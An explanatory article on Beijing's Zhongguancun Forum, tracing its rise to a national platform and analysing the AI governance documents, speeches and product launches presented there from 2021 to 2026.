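# The Zhongguancun Forum: Beijing's national science forum and its AI governance sessions

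## What the forum is and how it became a national platform, 2007 to 2022

The Zhongguancun Forum (中关村论坛, or ZGC Forum) is a science and innovation conference held in Beijing in most years since 2007. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), several other central bodies and the Beijing government now host it. Politicians speak there, officials publish policies, and institutes and companies show their newest AI systems, sometimes on the same day. Outsiders can learn more about Chinese AI policy from the forum if they know who is behind each announcement, which requires some knowledge of how the forum grew and how it works.

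Zhongguancun is an area of north-west Beijing that contains leading universities, research institutes and much of the city's technology industry. It was an obscure village before 1949, according to *Xi calls for openness, cooperation in science & technology at ZGC Forum* (2021), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The government built up colleges and laboratories there from the 1950s, and in 1988 Zhongguancun became China's first national high-tech development zone.

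The forum has a permanent theme, "Innovation and Development", and the organisers add a new one for each edition. It has been held almost every year. The official list in Beijing Municipal Government's *About ZGC Forum* runs from 2007 to 2026, with no entries for 2015, 2016 or 2022. The list shows ten editions before 2019, which matches the count in a notice from that year, Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Zhongguancun Forum*.

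### The rise to national level

The forum is usually said to have gained national status in 2020. The best official evidence for that date is Beijing Daily's *2020 ZGC Forum to open on September 17* (2020), which the city's foreign affairs office posted on its website. The State Council, China's cabinet, had approved that year's edition, and the notice refers to the forum's "position as a national specialized and forward-looking platform". However, the notice is not a decree upgrading the forum, and the other evidence suggests that the change took place over about three years.

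Central bodies were already sponsoring the forum in 2019. At a press conference that October, Zhai Lixin, who ran the Zhongguancun Administrative Committee, presented an edition "upgraded in all aspects", as China Daily reported in *Zhongguancun Forum set to open in Beijing* (2019). Its sponsors were MOST, the Beijing government, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ZGC Forum (2020), an invitation to the following edition, lists the same four hosts. The cabinet gave its approval that year. On 15 September 2021, a vice-mayor, Jin Wei, still said that Beijing "aims" to make the forum a national platform, as Du (2021) reported in *Zhongguancun Forum broadens its influence*. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping called it a state-level platform. China Daily's *每日一词∣中关村论坛 Zhongguancun Forum* (2021), a vocabulary column, attributes the change to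 a decision of the Party's central leadership but does not date it.

The rank of the speakers rose later than the forum's status. Xi sent a letter in 2019. In 2020 the most senior speakers were Cai Qi, then Beijing's Party secretary, and the science minister Wang Zhigang, who appeared by video, according to Beijing News' *Cai Qi delivers a speech at the opening ceremony* (2020). In 2021 Xi spoke by video and Vice-Premier Liu He declared the forum open. *Xi: Global scitech vision key* (Xu and Xin, 2021) quotes Jia Jingdun, an official at the Ministry of Science and Technology, on the "much higher level" of that edition.

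The forum's size is harder to track. The 2019 edition had 18 parallel forums and about 1,200 participants. The 2020 edition had 21 parallel sessions and about 2,600 representatives, according to CGTN's *Beijing sci-tech forum highlights innovation, global cooperation amid pandemic* (2020). Figures for the 2021 edition differ. Yuan (2021), in *Innovative products, new tech highlighted at 2021 ZGC Forum*, counted nearly 400 foreign participants from more than 40 countries and regions. China Daily's *ZGC Forum facilitates science, tech dialogue* (2022), published a year later, reported thousands of delegates from 66 countries and regions, with 17 branch venues overseas. The two counts probably cover different groups of people. The forum certainly grew, but these figures can't reliably show finer trends.

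The organisers almost certainly held no annual conference in 2022. They first scheduled it for 22 to 27 September, according to Xinhua's *2022 Zhongguancun Forum to be held in September* (2022). After a COVID-19 flare-up, they moved it to 25 to 30 November and planned 22 parallel sessions in 14 countries, according to CGTN's *2022 Zhongguancun Forum to kick off on November 25* (2022). Signs were up outside the convention centre by 11 November, but on 25 November, the planned opening day, China Daily still described the forum as "scheduled" for late that month. The next edition took place in May 2023 with the theme planned for 2022, "Open Cooperation for a Shared Future", according to CGTN's *2023 Zhongguancun Forum to be held in late May* (2023). The official list of editions includes 2021 and 2023 but not 2022.

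### How an edition works, and who controls which part

The 2025 annual conference is a good specimen. It had seven hosts, which Beijing Daily listed in *The Plenary Session of the 2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Convened* (2025):

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner
- the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees state-owned companies
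- the China Association for Science and Technology, the national body for scientists' societies
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the Beijing government

Together they put on 128 activities in five days, including 60 parallel forums, and expected more than 1,000 speakers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Major Event Upcoming in Zhongguancun* (2025).

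An executive committee prepares the forum, and in 2022 Cai Qi chaired it. Its members included ministers and the heads of the national academies, and one of its deputy directors was Xu Lin, a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, according to the Beijing Municipal Foreign Affairs Office's *Executive Committee of ZGC Forum Holds Plenary Meeting* (2022). The committee expected a successful forum to display China's "open and cooperative image", among other benefits. Publicity is one of the forum's purposes, so outsiders have reason to discount its claims accordingly.

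The hosts and whichever national leader attends dominate the opening ceremony, but they have less control over sessions further from the main stage. Officials may mostly listen at the plenary session, where the 2025 speakers included the Nobel laureate Serge Haroche, the mathematician Martin Hairer and the heads of a car maker and a robotics firm, none of whom speaks for the government. Parallel forums have their own sponsors, who choose the subject and the guests. Seven institutes and think tanks sponsored the one that Beijing Academy of Science and Technology described in *Global Science and Technology Innovation Think Tank Forum of 2020 ZGC Forum*. An official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Du that in 2021 the academy planned parallel forums on health and carbon neutrality because it had taken on those themes.

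The trade fair, which began in 2020, is for buyers and sellers of technology. The competition began in 2017 and matters mainly to start-ups. It has brought 219 companies more than 800 million yuan of government funding, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Outsiders are most likely to misunderstand the release of achievements, because the organisers present policies, research reports, city rankings and laboratory inventions in one programme under one label.

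News reports can therefore describe a vice-premier's speech, a city policy such as Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI, and an institute's product launch all as something "China" announced at the ZGC Forum. The vice-premier speaks for the central government, though usually in general terms. The city can commit its own money and departments, and the institute can commit only itself.

### Judging an announcement

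Four questions sort most of what comes out of the forum.

1. Who issued it? The name at the foot of the document counts for more than the stage on which someone presented it.
2. Does it bind anyone? A binding text has an addressee, a body that enforces it and a consequence for those who ignore it. Many policy texts have only the addressee.
3. Was it new? Organisers want a full programme of releases, which gives everyone involved a reason to bring out old material in a new cover.
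4. What followed? Budgets, detailed rules and court or agency decisions show up months later, and rarely at the forum.

National leaders' speeches usually reach the public as readouts, official summaries that state media publish, often in place of a transcript. A readout is reliable evidence of what the authorities want on the record, but poor evidence of what a leader left out, because an official has already decided what to keep. The state broadcaster can shorten a speech further. CGTN's *Key quotes from Xi Jinping's speech at 2021 Zhongguancun Forum* (2021) contains two quotations.

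The other complication is the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". It can describe a machine that does not injure its operator or the security of the state, so a translator has to choose between the English words. In July 2025 a group of Chinese institutes released a set of industry commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The single word *anquan* in the Chinese title became "Security and Safety" in the English one, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). When an official promises "AI safety" in an English report from the forum, the official may have been thinking of accidents, data leaks, national security or all of these. Readers can judge only from the surrounding sentences, which do not always make the meaning clear.

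### The 2021 edition

AI governance first had a prominent place at the forum of 24 to 28 September 2021, whose theme was "Intelligence, Health, Carbon Neutrality". The forum had 60 activities, and 576 companies and institutions exhibited. Its technology trade meeting listed nearly 3,000 projects, of which 29 led to signed agreements during the forum, according to *2021中关村论坛在北京举行* (2021), a notice in the science magazine 科技导报.

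Xi's speech opened the 2021 forum. According to Xinhua's bilingual readout, *习近平向2021中关村论坛视频致贺* (2021), he called on all countries to strengthen openness and cooperation in science and technology and to look together for solutions to global problems. He said China would take an active part in global innovation networks, promote basic research with others and strengthen the protection of intellectual property. The readout has one sentence on governance, in which Xi pledged that China would foster the idea of technology for good purposes and "improve global sci-tech governance".

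Artificial intelligence does not appear in the readout. Xi may have mentioned it and an editor may have cut it, but nobody can cite the speech as endorsing any AI policy, including the one released the next morning.

The part of the speech with the clearest follow-up was Xi's support for "a new round of pilot reforms" in Zhongguancun. In November 2021 the Party's central commission on reform approved a set of measures for these reforms, according to a later article on the area by the news site Huanqiu. Two months is very little time to draft such measures, so Xi was probably announcing work already under way. His statement is useful as a policy signal because it names a place and a policy instrument, which lets readers check later whether anything followed.

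### The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence

On the morning of 25 September, Xue Lan presented the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (新一代人工智能伦理规范) at the plenary session. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, headed the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, which wrote the Norms. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Five Major Innovation Achievements Released at 2021 ZGC Forum* (2021) lists the Norms among the session's five "major achievements". The others were a refrigerator for quantum research that works without liquid helium, a superconducting quantum chip and two rankings of the world's science cities.

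The Ministry of Science and Technology put the full text on its website the following day, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The text has 25 short articles. Article 3 contains six principles for all AI activities: advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and *anquan*, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve people's grasp of ethics.

Eighteen more specific articles follow, covering four kinds of activity: management, research and development, supply, and use. "Management" means planning, lawmaking, standards, resource allocation and supervision, which is largely the government's work. "Supply" covers production, operation and sales, and "use" covers buying, consuming and operating AI products. Some of the articles are quite concrete. Officials are to define the limits of their own powers over AI and not misuse those powers to infringe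 people's rights (Article 7). Suppliers must not use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition (Article 14), and they must tell users when a product contains AI (Article 16). Users who find security holes or gaps in regulation should report them (Article 21).

The passages on human control are the most relevant to AI safety. Under the fourth principle, people have full power to decide for themselves. They may accept or refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and halt an AI system at any time, so that AI stays "always under human control". The quoted wording comes from the English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The translation gives people a right to "terminate" AI systems, but the Chinese verb, 中止, is nearer to "suspend". Under Article 17,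 suppliers should also monitor their systems, prepare emergency mechanisms and be ready to help others intervene lawfully in a system.

This language is strong but unclear about who holds the rights. A customer can leave a conversation with a chatbot but cannot switch off the company's model, and no article specifies whether the right to halt a system belongs to the operator, a regulator or the public.

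The Norms have no enforcement mechanism and no punishments, as CSET's introduction notes. Under Articles 23 to 25, the committee interprets the Norms and guides their implementation, other bodies may write more detailed norms, and the text takes effect on publication.

Xue explained the choice of venue in a short interview on the website of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, of which he was dean. He said the forum was China's best-known on science and innovation and had influence abroad, so releasing the Norms there would spread them furthest. He gave no other reason for the choice and did not suggest that the venue gave the Norms extra authority. He also argued that if developers ignore the small problems of a new technology, the problems pile up until society turns against it and development stops. Norms, he said, give companies a clear standard and government departments a usable yardstick.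 He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that carry AI forward together. He was presenting ethics as a condition of growth, which suits the forum's permanent theme of innovation and development.

Judged by the four questions, the Norms have more authority than a think tank's paper but less than a ministry's rule. An expert committee issued them, and its name is the only one at the end of the text. However, the government office in charge of the national AI development plan had created the committee, and MOST published its work.

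They are not legally binding in themselves, although "must not" appears in them often. Article 20 flatly prohibits illegal uses and endangering national security, but the penalties for such conduct are in other laws.

The Norms were only partly new. The same committee had released eight principles in June 2019, and the preamble presents the Norms as a detailed implementation of them. The principles survive in a reprint, National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则*. Both lists include fairness, privacy, controllability and responsibility. "Agile governance" was a separate principle in 2019 and became an article on management in 2021. The Norms added the sorting of duties by type of activity and the principle about learning ethics.

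Article 24 let agencies, companies and universities write more detailed norms of their own. The first binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, less than six months after the forum. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies, and MOST was not among them.

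## The 2023 forum: the generative AI boom and Beijing's measures on general AI

The forum returned on 25 May 2023, six months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Chinese regulators were still writing rules for such products. The Cyberspace Administration had published draft rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on 10 April. The final version came out on 10 July, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun. Companies at the forum therefore knew binding rules were coming, but not their final wording.

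In February, the city of Beijing had already promised to support leading companies in building models to match ChatGPT and to explore a system for governing AI security and ethics, as Yang (2023) reported in *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built*. That month the city's economy and information technology bureau released a white paper at a conference that counted as part of the 2023 forum, although it took place three months before the opening ceremony. The bureau put the number of AI companies in Beijing at 1,048, or 29% of the national total, according to Chen (2023) in *Beijing leads the country in AI, technological innovation*.

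### Xi's letter and the AI sessions

Xi sent a letter in 2023 instead of speaking by video. Yin Li, Beijing's Party secretary, read it out at the opening, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a speech, according to China Daily (2023). The public text of the letter is a readout, Xinhua's *习近平向2023中关村论坛致贺信* (2023). Xi said that humanity needed international cooperation and openness more than ever. He also told Beijing to continue the pilot reforms in Zhongguancun and to take the lead in cutting-edge technology. Artificial intelligence appears in neither the Chinese nor the English version of the readout.

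The leadership was interested in general AI that spring, though Xi's letter did not show it. In late April the Politburo, the 24-member body of senior Party officials, had called for attention to general AI and to preventing its risks. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post by Heide for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, says no Politburo readout had promoted general AI before.

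AI was much more visible lower down the programme. The 2023 edition had 55 parallel forums and more than 150 events, according to Beijing Jiaotong University's *2023中关村论坛* (2023). In *Generative AI high on agenda at Zhongguancun forum in Beijing* (2023), CGTN counted at least five events about AI. A vice-mayor, Yu Yingjie, put AI first among the frontier fields the forum would focus on, ahead of quantum science and brain-computer interfaces, as Feng reported in *China's Zhongguancun Forum to focus on AI development and renewed international cooperation*.

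The parallel forum of 28 May dealt with large models, the big neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, conceded that such models "hallucinate", or make things up. He argued that they still had enormous commercial value, according to Pandaily's *"AI First" Applications are the Favorites of the Future, Says Kai-Fu Lee* (2023). Wang Haifeng, chief technology officer of the search company Baidu, showed the forum how its chatbot Ernie Bot answered questions, wrote poetry and worked as an office assistant, according to the company's own account, Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Highlights Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*.

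When speakers discussed risk with reporters, they mostly meant business risk. Lee told China Daily that foreign owners might shut off the open-source models Chinese companies relied on. However, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which summarises a 2023 study by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, names the forum and the BAAI Conference as the two conferences that year with in-depth discussion of AI risks. Both accounts may be right, since a reporter covering a trade event is more likely to report an investor's forecast than a panel on risk.

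### A count of Chinese models

The forum's most quoted figures came from Zhao Zhiyun, head of the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to MOST. Her institute had counted at least 79 Chinese models with more than one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models came from 14 provincial-level regions, including 38 from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong (Cheng, 2023, *China making headway in large-scale AI models*). Zhao said China and the United States together had produced 80% of the world's large models, but China still had to narrow the gap.

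These figures describe only May 2023. One billion parameters was a low threshold even then. ChatGLM-6B, a Tsinghua University model that the institute ranked among the three most influential open-source ones, had about six billion. The method also gives a laboratory's experiment the same weight as a product with millions of users. In press reports, Cheng wrote that half of the models were open source, while Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, wrote that more than half were.

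The ministry institute credited Beijing with almost half the country's large models two days before the city presented its policy for them. But it also found too little joint research between universities and companies, according to China Daily's *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023).

### The plan for an AI hub

Beijing announced two documents at the closing ceremony on 30 May, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The broader one is a plan to make the city an AI innovation hub "with global influence" between 2023 and 2025. By 2025, the city wanted a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan, growing by more than 10% a year, and five to ten new unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars). It also wanted more domestic chips in its computing centres and "a prototype for general artificial intelligence".

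The official English version, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), omits all of those numbers and reduces each of the plan's 16 tasks to a few sentences. Three of the tasks concern governance. Under task 3, the city will support research to make AI robust, explainable, fair and safe, and develop a graded system for evaluating it. Task 15 covers supervision, and task 16 covers ethics, including a second, expert review of the ethical assessments of high-risk research.

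The city has published two English versions of the plan, and they translate *anquan* differently. Task 15 is to "encourage the filing of safety assessments and algorithms" in one version and to "facilitate security assessment and algorithm filing" in the other.

The Chinese consultation draft, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案*, lists an AI parallel forum at the ZGC Forum among the events that the city should support, and names the forum as a platform for raising Beijing's international influence in AI. The city announced its AI plan at the forum, which officials had included in the draft as a way to publicize the plan.

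### The Measures: status and contents

The second document is the Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence, which the city wrote to carry out the hub plan. The city government published the final text on its website on 30 May 2023, and the law firm Merits & Tree recorded the publication in its monthly digest, *植德人工智能月刊* (2023). An entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023), gives the same date but wrongly lists the measures as "proposed" rather than enacted. This is perhaps because the city had released a draft for comment before the forum, as Jiang reported in *China's capital Beijing to provide state-sponsored computing resources to AI firms*. In 2024 several city agencies wrote an action plan expressly to implement both documents, translated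 in CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2024).

The Measures are final, but they are not a law. The English title obscures this because "measures" translates two different Chinese words. The national rules on generative AI are *banfa* (办法), a usual title for binding regulations. Beijing's document is a set of *cuoshi* (措施), steps that a government intends to take. Its clauses are instructions to the city itself. In the Beijing Municipal Government's English text, 20 of the 21 clauses begin with "Beijing shall", and the other begins with "Beijing aims".

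Clauses 1 to 3 cover computing power. The city will partner with cloud companies to arrange commercial computing for developers who need it urgently. It will also build two public computing centres and a platform to manage capacity across several clouds. This part comes first because American export controls had made advanced chips hard to buy.

**Data (clauses 4 to 6).** Beijing plans to give developers lawful training datasets, larger collections of Chinese text, a base for data training and a crowdsourcing platform for labelling. According to Jiang, officials had admitted in the draft that good Chinese-language material was scarce.

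**Algorithms (clauses 7 to 11).** This part covers training methods, evaluation, software for domestic chips and new routes to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI. Clause 8's Chinese heading, which Merits & Tree reprinted, refers to tools for collecting and managing training data, and its examples are data cleansing, labelling and content review. The English version has "effective governance tools for large models", which a reader would probably take to mean safety research. Under clause 9, which is closer to safety work, the city will set up "open service platforms dedicated to the evaluation of large models", with benchmarks for several kinds of model. The English text of clause 9 doesn't list dangers to test for or set a score that a model must reach before release.

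In clauses 12 to 17, the city proposes using general AI in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and urban management. Some of these uses could injure people, but none of the six clauses in the English text includes a safety condition.

**Regulation (clauses 18 to 21).** The Chinese heading of this part refers to a *baorong shenshen* (包容审慎) regulatory environment, literally "tolerant and prudent", a phrase Chinese officials use for light supervision of new industries. Under clause 18, the city supports trials of "inclusive and prudent" supervision in key parts of the Zhongguancun zone. Under clause 19, officials will keep in regular contact with developers and help security assessments and algorithm filings go smoothly. Clause 20 covers network security and personal data, including clarifying the responsibilities of "relevant entities".

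Clause 21 covers ethics, although its English translation does not use the word. The Chinese heading means "continue to strengthen the ethical governance of science and technology", but the English version reads "strengthening the management of principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities". The city promises a public service platform for this work and training in ethics review. The clause sets no penalty for developers who skip the review.

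### Support for industry and duties on developers

Seventeen of the 21 clauses in the Measures are about support or promotion, and much of the other four is about helping companies to comply. CGTN's *20 key scientific achievements praised at 2023 ZGC Forum* (2023) nevertheless put oversight first, describing the Measures as "strengthening and improving regulatory oversight while encouraging innovation".

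Merits & Tree did find three areas in the two documents where companies had obligations: data and privacy, security assessment and algorithm filing, and ethics review. However, the obligations in each area were based on existing or forthcoming national rules. MOST had published draft rules on ethics review in April 2023. The duty to assess and file is in Article 17 of the national rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. This duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", roughly those that people could use to spread views or organise. Seven national bodies, this time including MOST, issued the generative AI rules.

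The national rules could also lead to a product's removal, which the Measures could not. On 31 July, two weeks before the rules on generative AI took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to Xie and Zhao. The operator told developers that they lacked the licences required in China and pointed them to the existing rules on synthetic media. Companies could learn where to get cheap computing from the material the city released at the forum, but not what could get their products removed.

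### GovAI's reading of the documents

Heide's post for GovAI covers the Measures and a separate partnership programme, but not the hub plan. Heide presents the documents as evidence of "a clear policy shift" towards the technology that OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were pursuing, and identifies computing power as the chief obstacle. The post also describes the city's plans for more safety research and oversight.

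The text supports the point about computing power, and the Chinese heading of clause 1 even contains the word "urgent". But this part was not entirely new, as the city had launched the partnership programme with Alibaba, Baidu and other companies by 22 May, according to w.media's *Beijing Collaborates with Major Tech Firms to Boost AI Technology* (2023).

Whether there was a shift towards *general* AI depends on what the officials meant by the term. Heide notes that it can also mean "general-purpose" AI, and most of the Measures would suit a policy on chatbots in hospitals and banks. The main exceptions are Clause 11 and the hub plan's target of a prototype, which would have strengthened Heide's case. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) goes further and describes artificial general intelligence as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning,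 but two city government documents are weak evidence for such a large claim.

Heide's post says that models able to influence public opinion at scale will need security assessments. Assessments are required, but the requirement is national and depends on the kind of service a company offers to the public. A very capable model that stays inside a laboratory would not need one, while a modest public chatbot might.

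Heide also reports that the city wants non-profit third parties to write benchmarks and wants more work on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people intend. Neither is in the official English text, but that text is so condensed that the omission proves little. Concordia AI, quoted by Sixth Tone, also found calls for alignment research in some of that year's local policies, so Heide is probably right that the city included alignment. The city encouraged this research but did not require developers to show that their models were aligned.

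Concordia AI also suggested that Beijing's measures might foreshadow national policy. This is plausible for subsidies and computing, although Jin reported that Shanghai and Shenzhen introduced similar support at about the same time. On regulation, however, national drafts influenced the city's clauses.

### What came of the promises

The clearest follow-up is in computing. In 2025 Zhongguancun Science City, part of Haidian district, published a draft policy that encouraged suppliers to connect to the city's public AI computing platform, which evidently existed by then. It also proposed up to 300 million yuan a year for computing subsidies. Companies that used domestic computing would recover up to half their costs, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. These proposals were far more specific than anything in the 2023 text, and they added to the city's 2024 funding policies.

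In October 2025 the administration of Beijing's "sub-centre", in the east of the city, proposed one-off payments of up to one million yuan to companies that completed the legally required national filing for a generative AI service and put the product to good use.

Work on general agents, one of the research routes in clause 11, also produced Tong Tong, an agent in the form of a little girl. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) released it in 2024, according to a biography of the institute's director, Zhu Songchun. The Measures deserve limited credit for that, because the city and MOST had backed the institute since 2020. For AI in scientific research (clause 14), the city drafted a separate plan for 2025 to 2027, with a target of serving at least 100 organisations.

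Progress on evaluation and ethics was slower. The 2025 draft from Zhongguancun Science City still offered support for building national platforms for model evaluation and for safety and ethics. In March 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other central government departments adopted trial rules for AI ethics review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026).

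The pilot of lenient supervision is the hardest promise to check because the English text of Clause 18 gives a location but does not specify which rules officials would relax or by when.

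## The 2024, 2025 and 2026 forums: AI days, product launches and talks on governance

The forum's organisers held the first AI Day eleven months after Beijing published its measures on general AI, and they have held one at each forum since. Developers use it to show products, while city and district officials present their AI policies. National leaders speak at the opening ceremony but have said very little about AI there.

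### 2024: the first AI Day

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the opening of the 2024 conference, held from 25 to 29 April. According to the official readout, Beijing Daily's *2024 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Opens* (2024), he said China would expand cooperation in artificial intelligence, life sciences, green energy and advanced manufacturing. He linked this to "new quality productive forces", Xi's phrase for growth that comes from advanced technology. His examples of global challenges were climate change, environmental protection, energy security and food security. In the readout, Ding presents AI as a benefit to share and does not describe it as a risk.

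The leadership already had a position on AI risk, so its absence from the readout is weak evidence of what China's leaders thought. China had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 which, according to a later Xinhua commentary, called for AI to become safer and more controllable.

Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said China should "strengthen AI security governance", according to Fan (2024), in *Specialists stress global AI governance body*. He listed this alongside seizing the opportunities of AI, expanding international exchanges and upgrading industry. Fan mentions no rule, agency or deadline for it. "Security" is presumably a translation of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

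Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, made a more specific proposal. He called for a global institution for AI development and governance under the UN. He was speaking as an expert and could not commit the government. But the 2023 initiative had also supported discussing a UN institution, so his proposal was close to existing official policy and isn't evidence of a new one.

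Companies again talked about risk mainly as a problem of deployment. He Zhengyu, chief technology officer of the financial technology company Ant Group, said large language models posed problems of security, reliability, computing power and operating costs. He also complained that much AI hardware stood idle.

AI Day fell on 27 April. Lin Jinhua, a deputy director of the city's development and reform commission, promised more than 100 billion yuan over five years, according to Yuan (2024), in *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event*. That money was for Beijing's "business and financing environment", which covers far more than AI. Lin also promised up to 100 million yuan for AI projects that form part of major national strategic tasks. Haidian, the district that contains Zhongguancun, announced an international AI innovation zone. The district already had 1,300 AI businesses and 37 universities.

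At the same forum, Tsinghua University, Peking University, Baidu, Tencent and others formed the Zhongguancun AI Industry Alliance. Its members said they would work on algorithms, data and chips, spread the use of AI and build an "ecosystem" for it. Fan mentions no work on safety.

The best-known launch was BIGAI's agent Tong Tong. Most AI models learn patterns from very large datasets, but BIGAI's researchers said Tong Tong acted on "values" and an understanding of cause and effect, and that its daily training needed no more than ten A100 chips from the American company Nvidia. A staff member told Yuan that if the developers lower the agent's "fullness", it looks for food, and if they raise its "tidiness", it picks up bottles from the floor. The values in the demonstration were therefore settings that staff could adjust, which is less than people usually mean by the word. The demonstration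 could not support the researchers' further claim that Tong Tong had the complete mind and value system of a child of three or four.

BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, listed alignment with human emotions, ethics and moral concepts among the goals of general AI research. A product launch at this forum therefore came closer to addressing the technical problem of controlling AI than the vice-premier's speech did.

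Tsinghua and the company Shengshu Technology showed Vidu, a model that generated videos of up to 16 seconds from written descriptions. Zhu Jun, Shengshu's chief scientist, said Vidu could simulate the physical world and keep characters and scenes consistent. Shengshu returned to the claim about simulating the physical world two years later, when it showed robots.

### 2025: robots, and open models after DeepSeek

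Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing opened the 2025 conference, which ran from 27 to 31 March. Zhang sits on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee, the Party's small top leadership group, of which Ding is a member. The city's readout of the speech, Beijing Daily's *Zhang Guoqing Attends and Opens the 2025 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2025), does not mention AI. Neither does the shorter version on the State Council's website, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for mutually beneficial, win-win global sci-tech cooperation* (2025). Zhang talked about innovation in general and gave climate change and energy security as examples of global challenges.

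The ceremony also included a robot show. Nearly 100 humanoid robots from 15 companies worked around the venues as hosts, performers, receptionists and assistants, according to *Nation's expertise in AI tech spotlighted* (Zhang Linwan, 2025). More than 60 scientists, officials and executives took part in the programme's 17 AI-themed activities. CGTN counted at least five AI events in 2023, but the two counts may use different definitions.

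The main subject among investors was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had become famous two months earlier. DeepSeek had released them openly, so anyone could download, run and modify them. According to *Spotlight on AI as future game changer* (Cheng, 2025), which also covers that month's Boao Forum for Asia, Kai-Fu Lee said DeepSeek's success proved that "closed-source AI has no future". Two years earlier, Lee had worried that foreign owners might shut off the open models Chinese companies relied on, but now a Chinese company was supplying such models. Zhu Xiaohu, a partner at the investment firm GSR Ventures, told start-ups to build on open-source software and improve their products quickly.

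Lee also said that the cost of inference, or running a trained model, was falling tenfold each year, and he predicted a boom in applications designed around AI from the start. Shao Bin, director of the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, said that revolutionary applications were still scarce.

Despite much talk about open models, Zhang Linwan's list of the main AI releases includes none. It includes a programme for young talent, a collaboration on algorithms and TongTong 2.0, which BIGAI promoted as the world's first artificial general intelligence agent. Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), told reporters that spring that artificial general intelligence was at least five to ten years away. He meant a system that can match people at any real-world task. BIGAI can only have meant something much weaker, and it could make the claim because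 the term "general AI" is ambiguous.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, spoke by video link and raised the issue of regulation. He described autonomous systems as the final stage of AI, in which agents gradually replace people in existing organisations. He said China should use its industrial base to lead in this field and work with "like-minded countries" on regulation that reconciles development with safety. This differs from the route Zeng proposed in 2024. A group of like-minded countries could agree on rules faster than the whole UN, but countries outside the group would have little reason to follow them.

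Safety had no obvious session of its own. *2025 ZGC Forum* (Lu and Yu, 2025) lists embodied AI, general AI, talent and AI for science as the key issues at the AI sessions. The closest event to a safety session was a youth conference on 28 March with the slogan "technology for good" (环球网, 2025). Haidian's association for science and technology organised it as a supporting event, a lower category than a parallel forum.

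Wang Meiyan, a vice-chair of the city's science association, asked the participants to discuss AI safety and data privacy in depth. Yang Renquan, a deputy Party secretary of Haidian, wanted young scientists to be "gatekeepers" of ethics as well as explorers. He also told them that 76 large models from the district had completed the official filing. Zeng Yi gave one of the two keynote speeches, on AI for sustainable development, and the other was about drone swarms. By then Zeng also directed a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", which is research on keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human aims. Even with a safety specialist speaking, safety came up more in the welcoming speeches than in the talks.

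### 2026: governance in the speech, open source in the programme

Ding returned for the conference of 25 to 29 March 2026 and made three proposals. The first two were for more open innovation networks and wider cooperation. The third was for "more equitable and inclusive sci-tech governance for good", which would deal with regulatory conflicts, social risks and ethical challenges, according to Beijing Daily's *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026). His third proposal in 2024 had been joint research on problems such as climate change, whereas the 2026 one addressed problems that technology itself might cause.

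The English readout does not name AI. Its wording fits AI well, but it also fits gene editing and brain implants, and the forum had sessions on gene therapy and brain-computer interfaces. It would be fair to cite the speech as support for governing new technology, but not as a statement of AI policy.

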